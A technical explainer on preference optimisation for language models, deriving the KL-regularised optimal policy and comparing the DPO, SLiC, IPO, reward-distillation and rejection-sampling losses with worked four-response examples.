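# Preference optimisation for language models and sampling from the KL-regularised optimal policy

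## The objective and the policy that maximises it

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of that response relative to the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) are two early examples. Developers apply these methods late in an assistant's training, once the model can already write fluently and follow instructions.

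Preference optimisation methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then adjust the language model by trial and error until its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the trial and error but in theory targets the same probability distribution over responses, which has a short exact formula. The formula takes only a few lines of algebra to derive, but sampling from the distribution is much harder, and methods differ largely in how they handle that difficulty.

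### Policies, preference pairs and reward models

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens generated so far. The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the special token that ends it. Researchers call this distribution over responses a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule for choosing actions, where the action here is the complete response.

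In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good responses. The result is the supervised model, π_sft, which many papers call the base or reference model. Preference optimisation starts from π_sft and keeps a frozen copy to measure how far the model has moved from it during training.

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline before proposing its own method. In that pipeline, the supervised model generates both responses and human labellers pick between them. People find this easier than giving calibrated scores, but they often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% from two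 earlier RLHF projects. A model of the labels should therefore be probabilistic, to account for this disagreement.

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a reward r(x,y), a single number, and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response is preferred 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2 and 95% if it is higher by 3. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry's formal treatment in 1952. Statisticians have long used it to rank players from match results.

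A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers commonly take the supervised model, add a layer that outputs one number, and train it to minimise −log σ(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)) over the collected pairs. This is logistic regression on reward differences.

Assuming that one number per response suffices limits which preferences the model can represent. Four responses have six pairwise preference probabilities, but a Bradley–Terry model has only three free numbers to match them. The standard example of failure is a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry reward exists exactly when the log-odds of the preferences sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time, the log-odds sum to about 3 and no reward fits. Developers fit one anyway, and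 Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the target of training is then the Bradley–Terry model nearest to the data, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. So when the assumption fails, the learned reward depends partly on which pairs were collected.

Passing the loop test does not guarantee quality either, because a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers is consistent around every loop and becomes part of the reward.

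### The objective

Korbak and colleagues point out that the policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or shares it among the responses that tie for highest. A language model that could answer well in many ways would therefore end up giving one answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

A second problem arises with a learned reward, because the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for regularisation. Such errors are common. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model that agreed with held-out human labels on about 73% of summarisation pairs and 70% of assistant dialogues. Some of the mismatch is due to disagreement among annotators, but a policy strongly optimised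 for high scores can still find responses that score well because of the reward model's errors.

The remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from π_sft. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_sft) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π_sft(y|x)],

which is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the log of how much more probable π makes them than π_sft did. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always gives a response to which the supervised model assigned a 5% chance sits log 20, or about 3.0 nats, away. A policy that gives any probability to something π_sft could never produce sits infinitely far away. The order of the arguments matters too: KL(π‖π_sft) and KL(π_sft‖π) are generally different numbers.

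The objective that RLHF and DPO share is then

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_sft),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π, and the whole expression is averaged over prompts. The coefficient β, a positive number, works as a price: one nat of movement costs β units of reward.

In practice, training code can apply the penalty at each token and add the reward at the end of the response. This does not change the objective. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) notes that the expected sum of the token-level divergences equals the divergence over whole responses, provided both cover the same complete responses, including their endings.

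### Deriving the maximiser

An unrestricted policy can treat each prompt independently, so it is enough to fix one prompt x and find the best distribution over responses to it. The derivation follows the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues. First put the reward and the penalty under one sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · { r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_sft(y|x)] }.

Now take out a factor of −β. The reward becomes −r/β inside the braces, and since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move into the denominator of the log:

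J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) · log{ π(y|x) / [π_sft(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)] }.

This is nearly a KL divergence. The only trouble is that the quantity in square brackets does not sum to one over responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Call its sum Z(x), the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_sft(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_sft(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

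Substitute Z(x)·π*(y|x) for the square brackets. The factor Z(x) is the same for every y and the probabilities π(y|x) sum to one, so log Z(x) comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z(x).

The KL penalty measures a policy's divergence from the supervised model, where training starts, while the new KL term measures its divergence from the optimum, π*. The last line locates the maximum and also shows that any policy's shortfall on J is exactly β times its divergence from π*, so maximising J is equivalent to minimising that divergence. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the identity in this way.

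The derivation holds for any reward function. The maximiser is called the optimal policy, π*, when r is the true reward behind people's preferences, and the estimated optimal policy, π_r, when r is a trained reward model. Only π_r is available in practice, and errors in the reward model carry over to it. The maximum is also taken over all distributions, so an actual network may be unable to represent the maximiser exactly.

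Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the supervised model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. They prefer this reading for a practical reason, which is that it separates the choice of target distribution from the method of reaching it. It therefore also distinguishes between two ways a developer can fail, by choosing the wrong distribution or by not reaching the right one.

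### Four responses at β = 1

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A to D, which the supervised model gives with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so less likely responses have higher rewards. We set β = 1 and calculate column by column.

| Response | Supervised probability | Reward r | exp(r) | Probability × exp(r) | Optimal probability | Log of optimal ÷ supervised |
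|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.146 | −1.232 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.238 | −0.232 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.108 | 0.323 | 0.768 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 20.086 | 1.004 | 0.293 | 1.768 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | Z = 3.428 | 1.000 | |

The fifth column sums to Z = 3.428, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. The supervised model's mean reward is 0.3×1 + 0.15×2 + 0.05×3 = 0.75. Under the optimal policy it rises to 0.238×1 + 0.323×2 + 0.293×3 = 1.76.

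For the KL divergence, weight the last column by the optimal probabilities:

0.146×(−1.232) + 0.238×(−0.232) + 0.323×0.768 + 0.293×1.768 = −0.180 − 0.055 + 0.248 + 0.518 = 0.53 nats.

The objective therefore comes to 1.763 − 0.531 = 1.232, which is log 3.428, as the derivation requires.

C is the most probable response, although D has the highest reward. The supervised model makes C three times as probable as D, and at β = 1 an extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by only e, about 2.72. A small enough β would make D the most probable.

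The unchanged supervised model scores 0.75, since it incurs no penalty. Always answering D earns the full reward of 3 but incurs a penalty of 2.996 nats, for a score of 0.004, so with this penalty weight, maximising reward alone is worse than not training at all. Giving each response a probability of one quarter scores 1.19, only 0.04 below the best possible. The objective is fairly flat near its maximum, so rather different policies can score almost equally well.

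### What reward differences determine

Adding 10 to all four rewards multiplies Z and every entry in the exp(r) column by e^10, so the optimal probabilities don't change. The Bradley–Terry probabilities don't change either, because they depend only on differences between rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts for any shift f(x) that depends only on the prompt x.

So comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine the reward up to one free constant per prompt, and the optimal policy does not depend on that constant. The comparisons also determine the reward's scale, since doubling every reward would change D's chance of beating A from 95% to 99.8%. Doubling would also sharpen the optimal policy.

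Taking logs in the formula for π* and solving for the reward makes the constant explicit:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_sft(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last column of the table is the reward column minus 1.232, so the difference between D and A is 3 in both. Among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has Z(x) = 1 for every prompt, and it equals β times the log-ratio. For a policy in training, β times the log-ratio is its implicit reward, the reward for which the policy would already be optimal. The DPO loss can use the implicit reward in place of the true reward because Z cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's.

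Preference pairs leave the constant free, so they carry no information about whether a response is good in absolute terms, or whether the best answer to one prompt beats the best answer to another. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) criticise one consequence in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*: both responses in a pair may be better than what the model currently writes, yet one is still labelled "rejected". Methods that need a score for each response have to fix the constant by convention. Liu and colleagues set the reward of a chosen baseline response to zero, which makes the reward of any other response the log-odds that it beats the baseline. With A as baseline, D's 95.3% chance of winning converts back to a reward of 3.

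### Why the formula does not give a sampler

With four responses, Z(x) is easy to compute by hand. This is infeasible for a real model because Z(x) sums over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of a hundred tokens.

Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from π_sft, so one could try to estimate it by sampling. The estimate is unreliable because rare responses with high rewards dominate the average. In the four-response example, D contributes 1.004 of the total of 3.428 but appears only once in twenty draws on average. Ten draws miss it 60% of the time, and the estimate then averages about 2.55. The problem worsens quickly as β falls. For rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate at β = 0.1 would take roughly 10^40 samples. *On KL-Regularized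 Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the natural sample estimate of β log Z is also too low on average; with a single response, it equals that response's reward.

Matrenok and colleagues make Z exact by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. For continuous rewards, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards looked like, so Z becomes β(e^(1/β) − 1). This changes the objective, because the policy now maximises rank among the reference model's responses instead of the original reward.

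Even a known Z would not produce samples. The formula then gives the probability of any response someone hands it, but it does not find the responses worth handing over. A language model finds responses by writing them token by token, and the reward arrives only when the response is complete. An exact token-by-token rule does exist. For a prefix h (the prompt plus the tokens so far), let V(h) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways π_sft might finish it. Then the optimal probability of a next token a is proportional to

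π_sft(a|h) · V(h followed by a).

For example, suppose that A and D begin with one token while B and C begin with another. The supervised model picks the first opening with probability 0.55 and the second with 0.45. The averages V are (0.500 + 1.004)/0.55 = 2.74 and (0.815 + 1.108)/0.45 = 4.28, so the optimal policy picks the first opening with probability 0.439. Averaging the plain rewards behind each opening, 0.27 and 1.33, and exponentiating afterwards would give 0.297. This is far too low because it undervalues an opening that usually leads to A and occasionally to D.

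But V is as hard to compute as Z, since Z(x) is V at the empty response. Rohatgi and colleagues note that evaluating V is typically intractable, so people train a network to approximate it, and small errors then accumulate. In one of their constructions, the approximation is off by a small fraction ε at some prefixes, and the distribution over whole responses moves away from π* by an amount that grows like ε times the square root of the response length, until the approximation fails entirely.

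There are three broad ways around the problem. Reinforcement learning generates responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the weights step by step to increase J. Policy fitting, which includes DPO, trains a policy to satisfy the relation between rewards and log-ratios on whatever responses are available, using differences between responses to the same prompt so that Z cancels. Reweighting leaves the language model unchanged, draws many responses from it, and keeps or discards them according to exp(r/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents whose weights are inaccessible.

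All three depend on π_sft producing good responses often enough for sampling to find them. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed for a simplified class of policies. Up to constant factors, any algorithm that learns by sampling from such models needs at least as many samples as the smaller of the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_sft(y|x) and exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward. In the four-response example, the largest ratio is 5.9, for response D, and exp(R_max/β) is 20.1. Both can be extremely large for a long response that π_sft almost never produces.

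## Choosing the loss: DPO, SLiC and their variants

Policy fitting trains the language model on preference pairs by lowering a loss, a number that falls as the model's probabilities agree better with the labels. The losses in this family have similar formulas, but they differ in how far apart they push the probabilities of the two responses and in whether training has a stopping point when the labels never conflict.

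### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the formula that expresses reward through the optimal policy:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_sft(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues substitute this for both rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, where the two β log Z(x) terms cancel:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( β log[π*(y₁|x)/π_sft(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π_sft(y₂|x)] ).

The equation no longer contains the intractable sum or the reward. The right-hand side now depends only on probabilities that a language model can compute for a given response. The equation predicts preference labels, and its only unknown is π*, which can be estimated from labelled data in the usual way, by maximum likelihood. DPO therefore replaces π* with the trainable policy π_θ and adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

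Write Δ for the log-ratio gap between the two responses in a pair:

Δ = log[π_θ(chosen|x)/π_sft(chosen|x)] − log[π_θ(rejected|x)/π_sft(rejected|x)].

The DPO loss on one pair is −log σ(βΔ). It is the ordinary reward-model loss, with the policy's implicit reward in place of the reward network's output. Training starts from π_θ = π_sft, where Δ is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every pair.

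We can check this at β = 1 with responses B and D from the four-response example. Their rewards are 1 and 3, so D should win with probability σ(2) = 0.881. The optimal policy's log-ratios for B and D are −0.232 and 1.768, which also differ by 2, so they give the same preference probability.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights is

−β · σ(−βΔ) · [∇ log π_θ(chosen|x) − ∇ log π_θ(rejected|x)].

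A training step moves against this gradient, raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. The size of the step is scaled by σ(−βΔ), the probability under the current policy that the rejected response is preferred. At β = 1, this factor is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.88 when the policy ranks a pair the wrong way round with Δ = −2, and 0.12 when it ranks a pair correctly with Δ = 2. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

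The weighting also lets Δ settle at a stable value. Suppose many labellers compare B and D when Δ has reached 2 in D's favour. The 88.1% of comparisons that favour D each push Δ up with weight 0.119, and the 11.9% that favour B each push it down with weight 0.881. The total push is about 0.105 in each direction, so Δ stays at 2. Below 2 the total upward push is larger, and above 2 the downward push is larger, so training moves Δ back towards 2. If no labellers chose B, nothing would push Δ down and there would be no equilibrium.

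We can infer little from a correct gap about what the model will write. The supervised model makes B six times as probable as D, so a policy that has reached Δ = 1 ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward but still generates B more than twice as often as D. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this ranking as the share of comparisons in which training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other. They warn that this measure does not establish that responses are better, since both probabilities may have fallen. For example, a policy that gives B 1%, D 1.23%, and A and C the remaining 98% has the same loss on this pair as the optimal policy. The gaps determine the probabilities only when comparisons link all four responses, because the gaps then fix every ratio and the probabilities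 must sum to one.

### SLiC and the hinge loss

SLiC began as a way of making a model's probabilities follow the similarity of its outputs to a reference text. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity with human preference. Their loss on one pair is

max(0, δ − log π_θ(chosen|x) + log π_θ(rejected|x)) − λ log π_θ(y_ref|x).

The first term is zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by the margin δ. Below that margin the term's slope is constant, so the gradient weights a badly misordered pair the same as a nearly correct one.

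The second term is ordinary supervised training on a target response y_ref, with weight λ. The target can be the human-written response from the fine-tuning data or the best-ranked of the model's own candidates, and the choice made little difference in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. They used this cross-entropy term in place of the KL penalty to avoid keeping a second copy of the supervised weights in memory, which limits the size of the model one can train. The two penalties differ, however. If the targets were samples from π_sft, minimising the cross-entropy would minimise KL(π_sft‖π_θ), whereas the objective behind DPO penalises the reverse, KL(π_θ‖π_sft).

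Liu and colleagues noticed that both methods are binary classifiers. Each takes two responses and predicts which one wins. DPO computes log-odds of γΔ for the chosen response and applies the logistic loss, which makes it a logistic regression with a fixed slope and no intercept. (Standard DPO sets γ = β, while Liu and colleagues treat γ as a separate setting.) SLiC applies the hinge loss, the loss of a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to keep the two classes a fixed margin apart. With δ = 1/γ, the first term of SLiC becomes, up to a constant factor,

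max(0, 1 − γ[log π_θ(chosen|x) − log π_θ(rejected|x)]).

Liu and colleagues call SLiC "almost" equivalent to a support vector machine. Their version leaves out the cross-entropy term, which they found did not help significantly. The original SLiC also picks its pairs through a knockout tournament among candidates. SLiC omits π_sft from the log-odds, which matters more to what it estimates than either of these differences.

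Under the supervised model, D's log-probability is 1.79 below B's. If a labeller picks D over B, SLiC with δ = 1 pushes until D is e times as probable as B, which changes their log-ratio by 2.79. The optimal policy makes D only 1.23 times as probable as B, so SLiC would still assign that policy a loss of 0.79 and keep raising D's probability relative to B's. If a labeller picks A over D, the ranking term contributes no gradient, because A is already ten times as probable as D and log 10 exceeds the margin. The optimal policy multiplies the supervised model's odds by the exponential of the reward difference over β, while SLiC replaces those odds with a fixed ratio.

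Liu and colleagues' repair is to divide by π_sft, as DPO does. They call the result hinge-norm:

max(0, 1 − γΔ).

Every pair now starts with a loss of 1, which falls to zero when Δ = 1/γ. The division has some independent support. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) found that omitting it caused a small but consistent drop in quality on a summarisation task.

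### The squared loss of IPO

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the loss

(Δ − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is the weight on the KL penalty, the counterpart of β. A gap above the target costs as much as one the same distance below it.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, explains that Azar and colleagues designed IPO to avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption. They replaced the reward in the objective with Ψ(P(y beats y′)), where Ψ is any non-decreasing function, y comes from the policy in training and y′ comes from a fixed comparison policy. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as DPO's. IPO uses the probability unchanged, so its reward is a response's chance of beating one drawn from the comparison policy. This reward is defined even when preferences are cyclic.

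### What each loss estimates with unlimited data

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family of losses, f(βΔ), where f is logistic for DPO, squared for IPO and hinge for SLiC. Their version of SLiC includes the division by π_sft, so it is really hinge-norm. They prove that the policy with the lowest loss is the optimal policy for the reward that would minimise the same loss in reward-model training. The best policy under each loss therefore has the form π_sft·exp(r/β)/Z, with an r that depends on the loss.

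The logistic loss recovers the correct reward differences if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Wills and colleagues show that a predictor free to fit each pair separately minimises this loss exactly when it outputs the log-odds of the preference. For D against B, the log-odds are log(0.881/0.119) ≈ 2. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds are reward differences, so a single policy can match them for every pair, and that policy is π*. Recovering π* also requires a flexible enough network and pairs that cover the responses that matter.

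The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as three responses in a cycle where each beats the next 73% of the time. By symmetry, DPO minimises its loss in this case by giving all three the same implicit reward. It then predicts 50% for every pair, at an average loss of 0.693 per comparison, whereas a model that could predict each pair separately would reach 0.582. Wills and colleagues take the sum of log-odds around each triple of responses, square it and average over triples. They show that multiples of this average bound the excess loss from above and, under extra conditions, from below. The average is a property of the preferences, so a larger network does not reduce it.

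IPO's squared loss recovers each response's win rate. If pairs are drawn uniformly from A to D, and a response wins half the time against itself, the win rates are 0.234, 0.405, 0.595 and 0.766. The order matches the true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, but D's lead over A is only 0.53, and it could never exceed 1 however large the difference in reward. IPO therefore targets the optimal policy for a compressed reward rather than π*. Someone who distrusts large reward differences may consider this an advantage.

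The hinge loss discards more information about how strongly one response is preferred. For a single pair, it is smallest at Δ = 1/γ in favour of the likelier winner, whether that response wins 51% or 99% of the time. Tang and colleagues cite a general result from classification theory that guarantees the right sign for a broad class of losses when the predictor can treat each pair separately. They note that the size of the prediction can differ drastically between losses.

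A policy cannot set each gap separately, so when many pairs share responses, the gaps do reflect some information about preference strength. This information is unreliable. In the running example, with all six pairs equally common and γ = 1, hinge-norm produces gaps of 1 between A and B, B and C, and C and D, which happen to equal the true reward differences. If every reward is doubled, D beats C 88% of the time instead of 73%. The logistic loss then correctly produces gaps of 2, but the hinge-norm gaps stay at 1.

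SLiC therefore estimates π* only loosely, for two reasons. The hinge loss responds mainly to which response wins, and the original version measures the margin on raw probabilities, without accounting for the supervised model's odds. Hinge-norm fixes only the second problem. Neither problem shows that SLiC trains worse models, since a policy can differ from π* and still write good responses.

With limited data, the curvature of the loss matters too. The logistic loss has a second derivative of 0.25 at a predicted log-odds of 0, 0.105 at 2 and 0.018 at 4, so an error in a large log-odds barely changes the loss, and the data determine such values poorly. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the distance from the ideal policy that gets looser as curvature falls, and the squared loss did better than the logistic in their summarisation experiment.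 But they define the ideal policy as the one that minimises the loss being used, so the theorem shows that the squared loss's minimiser is easier to approach, not that it is a better policy than the logistic loss's minimiser.

### When the labels are only yes or no

A reward model that scores B at 1 and D at 3 implies that D should beat B 88.1% of the time. Pipelines often discard this probability. Zhao and colleagues have a ranking model compare two candidates and keep only the winner, and Liu and colleagues likewise train on pairs that record which response won. A ranker that favours D picks it every time, which removes the 11.9% of labels that would have favoured B and pushed the gap between their scores down.

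The table gives the log-ratio gap in D's favour that minimises each loss on this one pair, before and after the change. The values are for γ = 1, an IPO target of 1, and SLiC with a margin of 1 and no cross-entropy term.

| Loss | D wins 88.1% of comparisons | D wins every comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.00 | no finite minimum |
| Hinge-norm | 1.00 | any gap of 1 or more |
| IPO | 0.76 | 1.00 |
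| SLiC | 2.79 | any gap of 2.79 or more |

The DPO loss is now 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.00005 at 10, and it always falls further if the gap widens. The same is true of any set of pairs that a policy can rank without error, just as the coefficients in logistic regression grow without bound when a line separates the data perfectly.

If the ranker labels all six pairs among A to D, the DPO loss approaches its lower limit of zero only as the policy's probability of answering D approaches 1. At β = 1, a policy that always answers D does worse on the original objective than the supervised model did before preference training. In a similar example with three responses, Tang and colleagues found that the logistic loss made the policy converge on the single winning response even at β = 1, while the hinge and squared losses kept it closer to its starting point.

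The problem also arises with human labels. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out that preference datasets often contain only one annotation per pair, so a model with billions of parameters can treat each label as certain. Human disagreement helps somewhat, because similar pairs get conflicting labels and a network that has not memorised every pair has to average over them. Labels from a ranker that scores responses consistently do not contain these conflicts.

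A finite stopping point may still be a poor one. With yes-or-no labels, γ, δ or τ determines the size of the final gap, because the data no longer contain it. Zhao and colleagues used a margin of 1. Liu and colleagues usually used a γ of 0.05, which corresponds to a margin of 20 and multiplies the odds between two responses by about 485 million. Over a forty-token summary this is half a nat per token, which is less extreme than it sounds but still a loose constraint.

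Fisch and colleagues describe how IPO can shrink the gap between two responses when the data include more evidence that one is better. Suppose y₂ is labelled better than y₁, y₃ is labelled better than y₂, and the target gap is 1. IPO places y₃ above y₁ by 2. Adding the label that y₃ is better than y₁ shrinks their gap to 1.33, because the loss now also pulls that pair's gap towards 1.

In practice, people stop DPO training early. Liu and colleagues, for example, kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to their ranking model. The losses also behave alike early in training. Tang and colleagues show that near Δ = 0 any smooth loss in the family approximates a squared loss, which for DPO has its minimum at Δ = 2/β. This may be part of why they found similar performance across losses once they had tuned β for each. But with early stopping and yes-or-no labels, the learning rate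 and the number of steps help determine how far the policy moves, and the argument that DPO recovers π* no longer applies.

Minimising the DPO loss also doesn't guarantee that chosen responses become likely. Fisch and colleagues analyse the case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. A policy then minimises the loss in the limit as long as every rejected response falls to zero probability and every chosen response keeps some probability, however small. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data. Changing β affects how fast training approaches the minimum, but not which policies minimise the loss.

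They also study a toy model that draws every word independently from the same distribution. If the vocabulary has four words, all equally likely at first, and "the cat sat" is chosen over "the dog sat", training raises the probability of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". The probability of the chosen response first rises from 1.6% to about 2.2%, then falls as "cat" takes probability from "the" and "sat". By the time Δ reaches 4, it is down to 0.9%, while "cat cat cat" has a probability of 47%. Real language models condition each word on the ones before it, so the example exaggerates the effect, but it explains why the chosen response's probability is at risk of falling when the two responses differ in only a few words.

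A finite target for Δ does not prevent this drift, because Δ constrains only a ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism of both IPO and DPO. SLiC's cross-entropy term does act on the probability of an individual response, which is a reason to keep it, though comparing win rates might not show this benefit.

### Matching an explicit reward model

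Fisch and colleagues' remedy is to keep the reward model's scores. They train a reward model on the preference data, compute its score for every response once, in advance, and then minimise

[ r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − βΔ ]²,

where Δ is now the log-ratio gap of y₁ over y₂. They call this reward-model distillation, after the practice of training one network to reproduce another's outputs. For D and B the target at β = 1 is 2, the gap that the yes-or-no label had lost. The pairs need no labels and their order makes no difference. Training costs little more than DPO, since scoring a response is much faster than generating one.

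If the pairs cover every possible response and the supervised model gives each response nonzero probability, the minimiser is exactly the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. The proof holds for any finite reward and does not use the Bradley–Terry model, so with a trained reward model the method's target is the estimated optimal policy π_r. The logistic loss would have the same minimiser on these two responses if it used the probability 0.881 as a soft label, so the essential step is to include the strength of the preference in the loss, and the squared form is a convenience.

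To avoid these infinities, Fisch and colleagues rely on the reward model's outputs being finite, which gives the policy a finite target, and on developers being able to regularise and inspect the reward model separately from the policy. The reward model is trained on the same labels, and its loss does not guarantee moderate scores. Its errors also still pass directly into the policy. To guard against them, Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version, which takes several plausible reward models and maximises the policy's improvement over the supervised model under the least favourable one. In training, this amounts to matching the reward model closest to the policy's current implicit reward, plus a penalty on KL(π_sft‖π_θ).

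They tested the methods on summaries of Reddit posts with a small language model, PaLM-2-XS. A reward model trained on human preferences provided the ground truth, both for relabelling all the pairs and for scoring the results. From the relabelled data they drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% to imitate a dataset with a misleading correlation. Because the reward model tended to favour longer summaries, the sets in which shorter ones usually won were the hard cases.

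In the sets where the longer summary won at most half the time, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO, and a pessimistic ensemble of five reward models generally did best. Where longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with only the KL(π_sft‖π_θ) penalty added did no better than the distillation methods, which suggests that most of the improvement came from matching the scores. Fisch and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 100 for DPO, so a poor choice of β probably doesn't explain why it did worse.

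The gain almost vanished on data without an artificial bias. On Anthropic's Helpfulness dialogues, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the ensemble won 65.8% of comparisons against the supervised model, single-model distillation won 65.6% and DPO won 64.2%. When single-model distillation and DPO were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time. The ensemble beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%.

The ensemble also succeeded on the biased summaries partly because Fisch and colleagues knew about the bias in advance. They trained its five members on subsets in which longer summaries won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, so at least one member was likely to lack the bias in the training data. A developer can do this only after identifying the bias. Building an ensemble from successive checkpoints of one reward model doesn't require that knowledge, but Fisch and colleagues saw no gain when they tried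 it.

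## Whether training pairs must come from the optimal policy

Every loss in the DPO family needs pairs of responses, but none of the formulas specifies where the pairs come from. Liu and colleagues argue that they should come from the optimal policy π*, the target distribution of training. Their method, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), therefore draws responses approximately from the estimated optimal policy π_r, uses a reward model to choose the winner of each pair, and trains on the result. If they are right, DPO on an ordinary preference dataset has a flaw that more data cannot fix. Even if they are wrong, the source of the pairs may still affect how quickly or reliably training reaches π*.

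### The maximum-likelihood argument

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters under which the observed data would have been most probable. Liu and colleagues' argument runs as follows:

1. The goal is to estimate π*, which is a probability distribution, so this is a density estimation problem.
2. Maximum-likelihood estimation of a distribution requires samples from that distribution.
3. DPO trains on pairs from other policies, often an unknown mixture, and SLiC trains on pairs from the supervised model.
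4. Neither method therefore computes the maximum-likelihood estimate of π*, even if people label fresh pairs from the supervised model.
5. Nobody can get human labels on pairs from π* itself, but π_r is closer to π* than the other sources are, so the pairs should come from π_r.

The trouble is in step 2. Someone who wants the distribution of heights among Dutch adults does have to measure Dutch adults, because the heights are the data. In preference training the data are the labels. The probability of one record in the dataset is

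P(y₁, y₂, label | x) = μ(y₁, y₂ | x) · P(label | x, y₁, y₂),

where μ is whatever process produced the two responses. Only the second factor depends on π*, through the Bradley–Terry formula. After taking logs, μ contributes a term without any trainable parameters, so maximising the likelihood of the whole record is the same as minimising the DPO loss, whatever μ is. Logistic regression works this way in general. A pharmacologist who models recovery as a function of dose can pick the doses freely, since the model describes recovery at a given dose and makes no claim about how common each dose is.

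If the pairs came from π*, the first factor would be π*(y₁|x)·π*(y₂|x), which depends on the unknown policy. The full likelihood would then include log π_θ(y₁|x) + log π_θ(y₂|x), which the DPO loss omits. So the DPO loss is the complete likelihood for pairs from the supervised model but only part of it for pairs from π*, which is the reverse of step 4.

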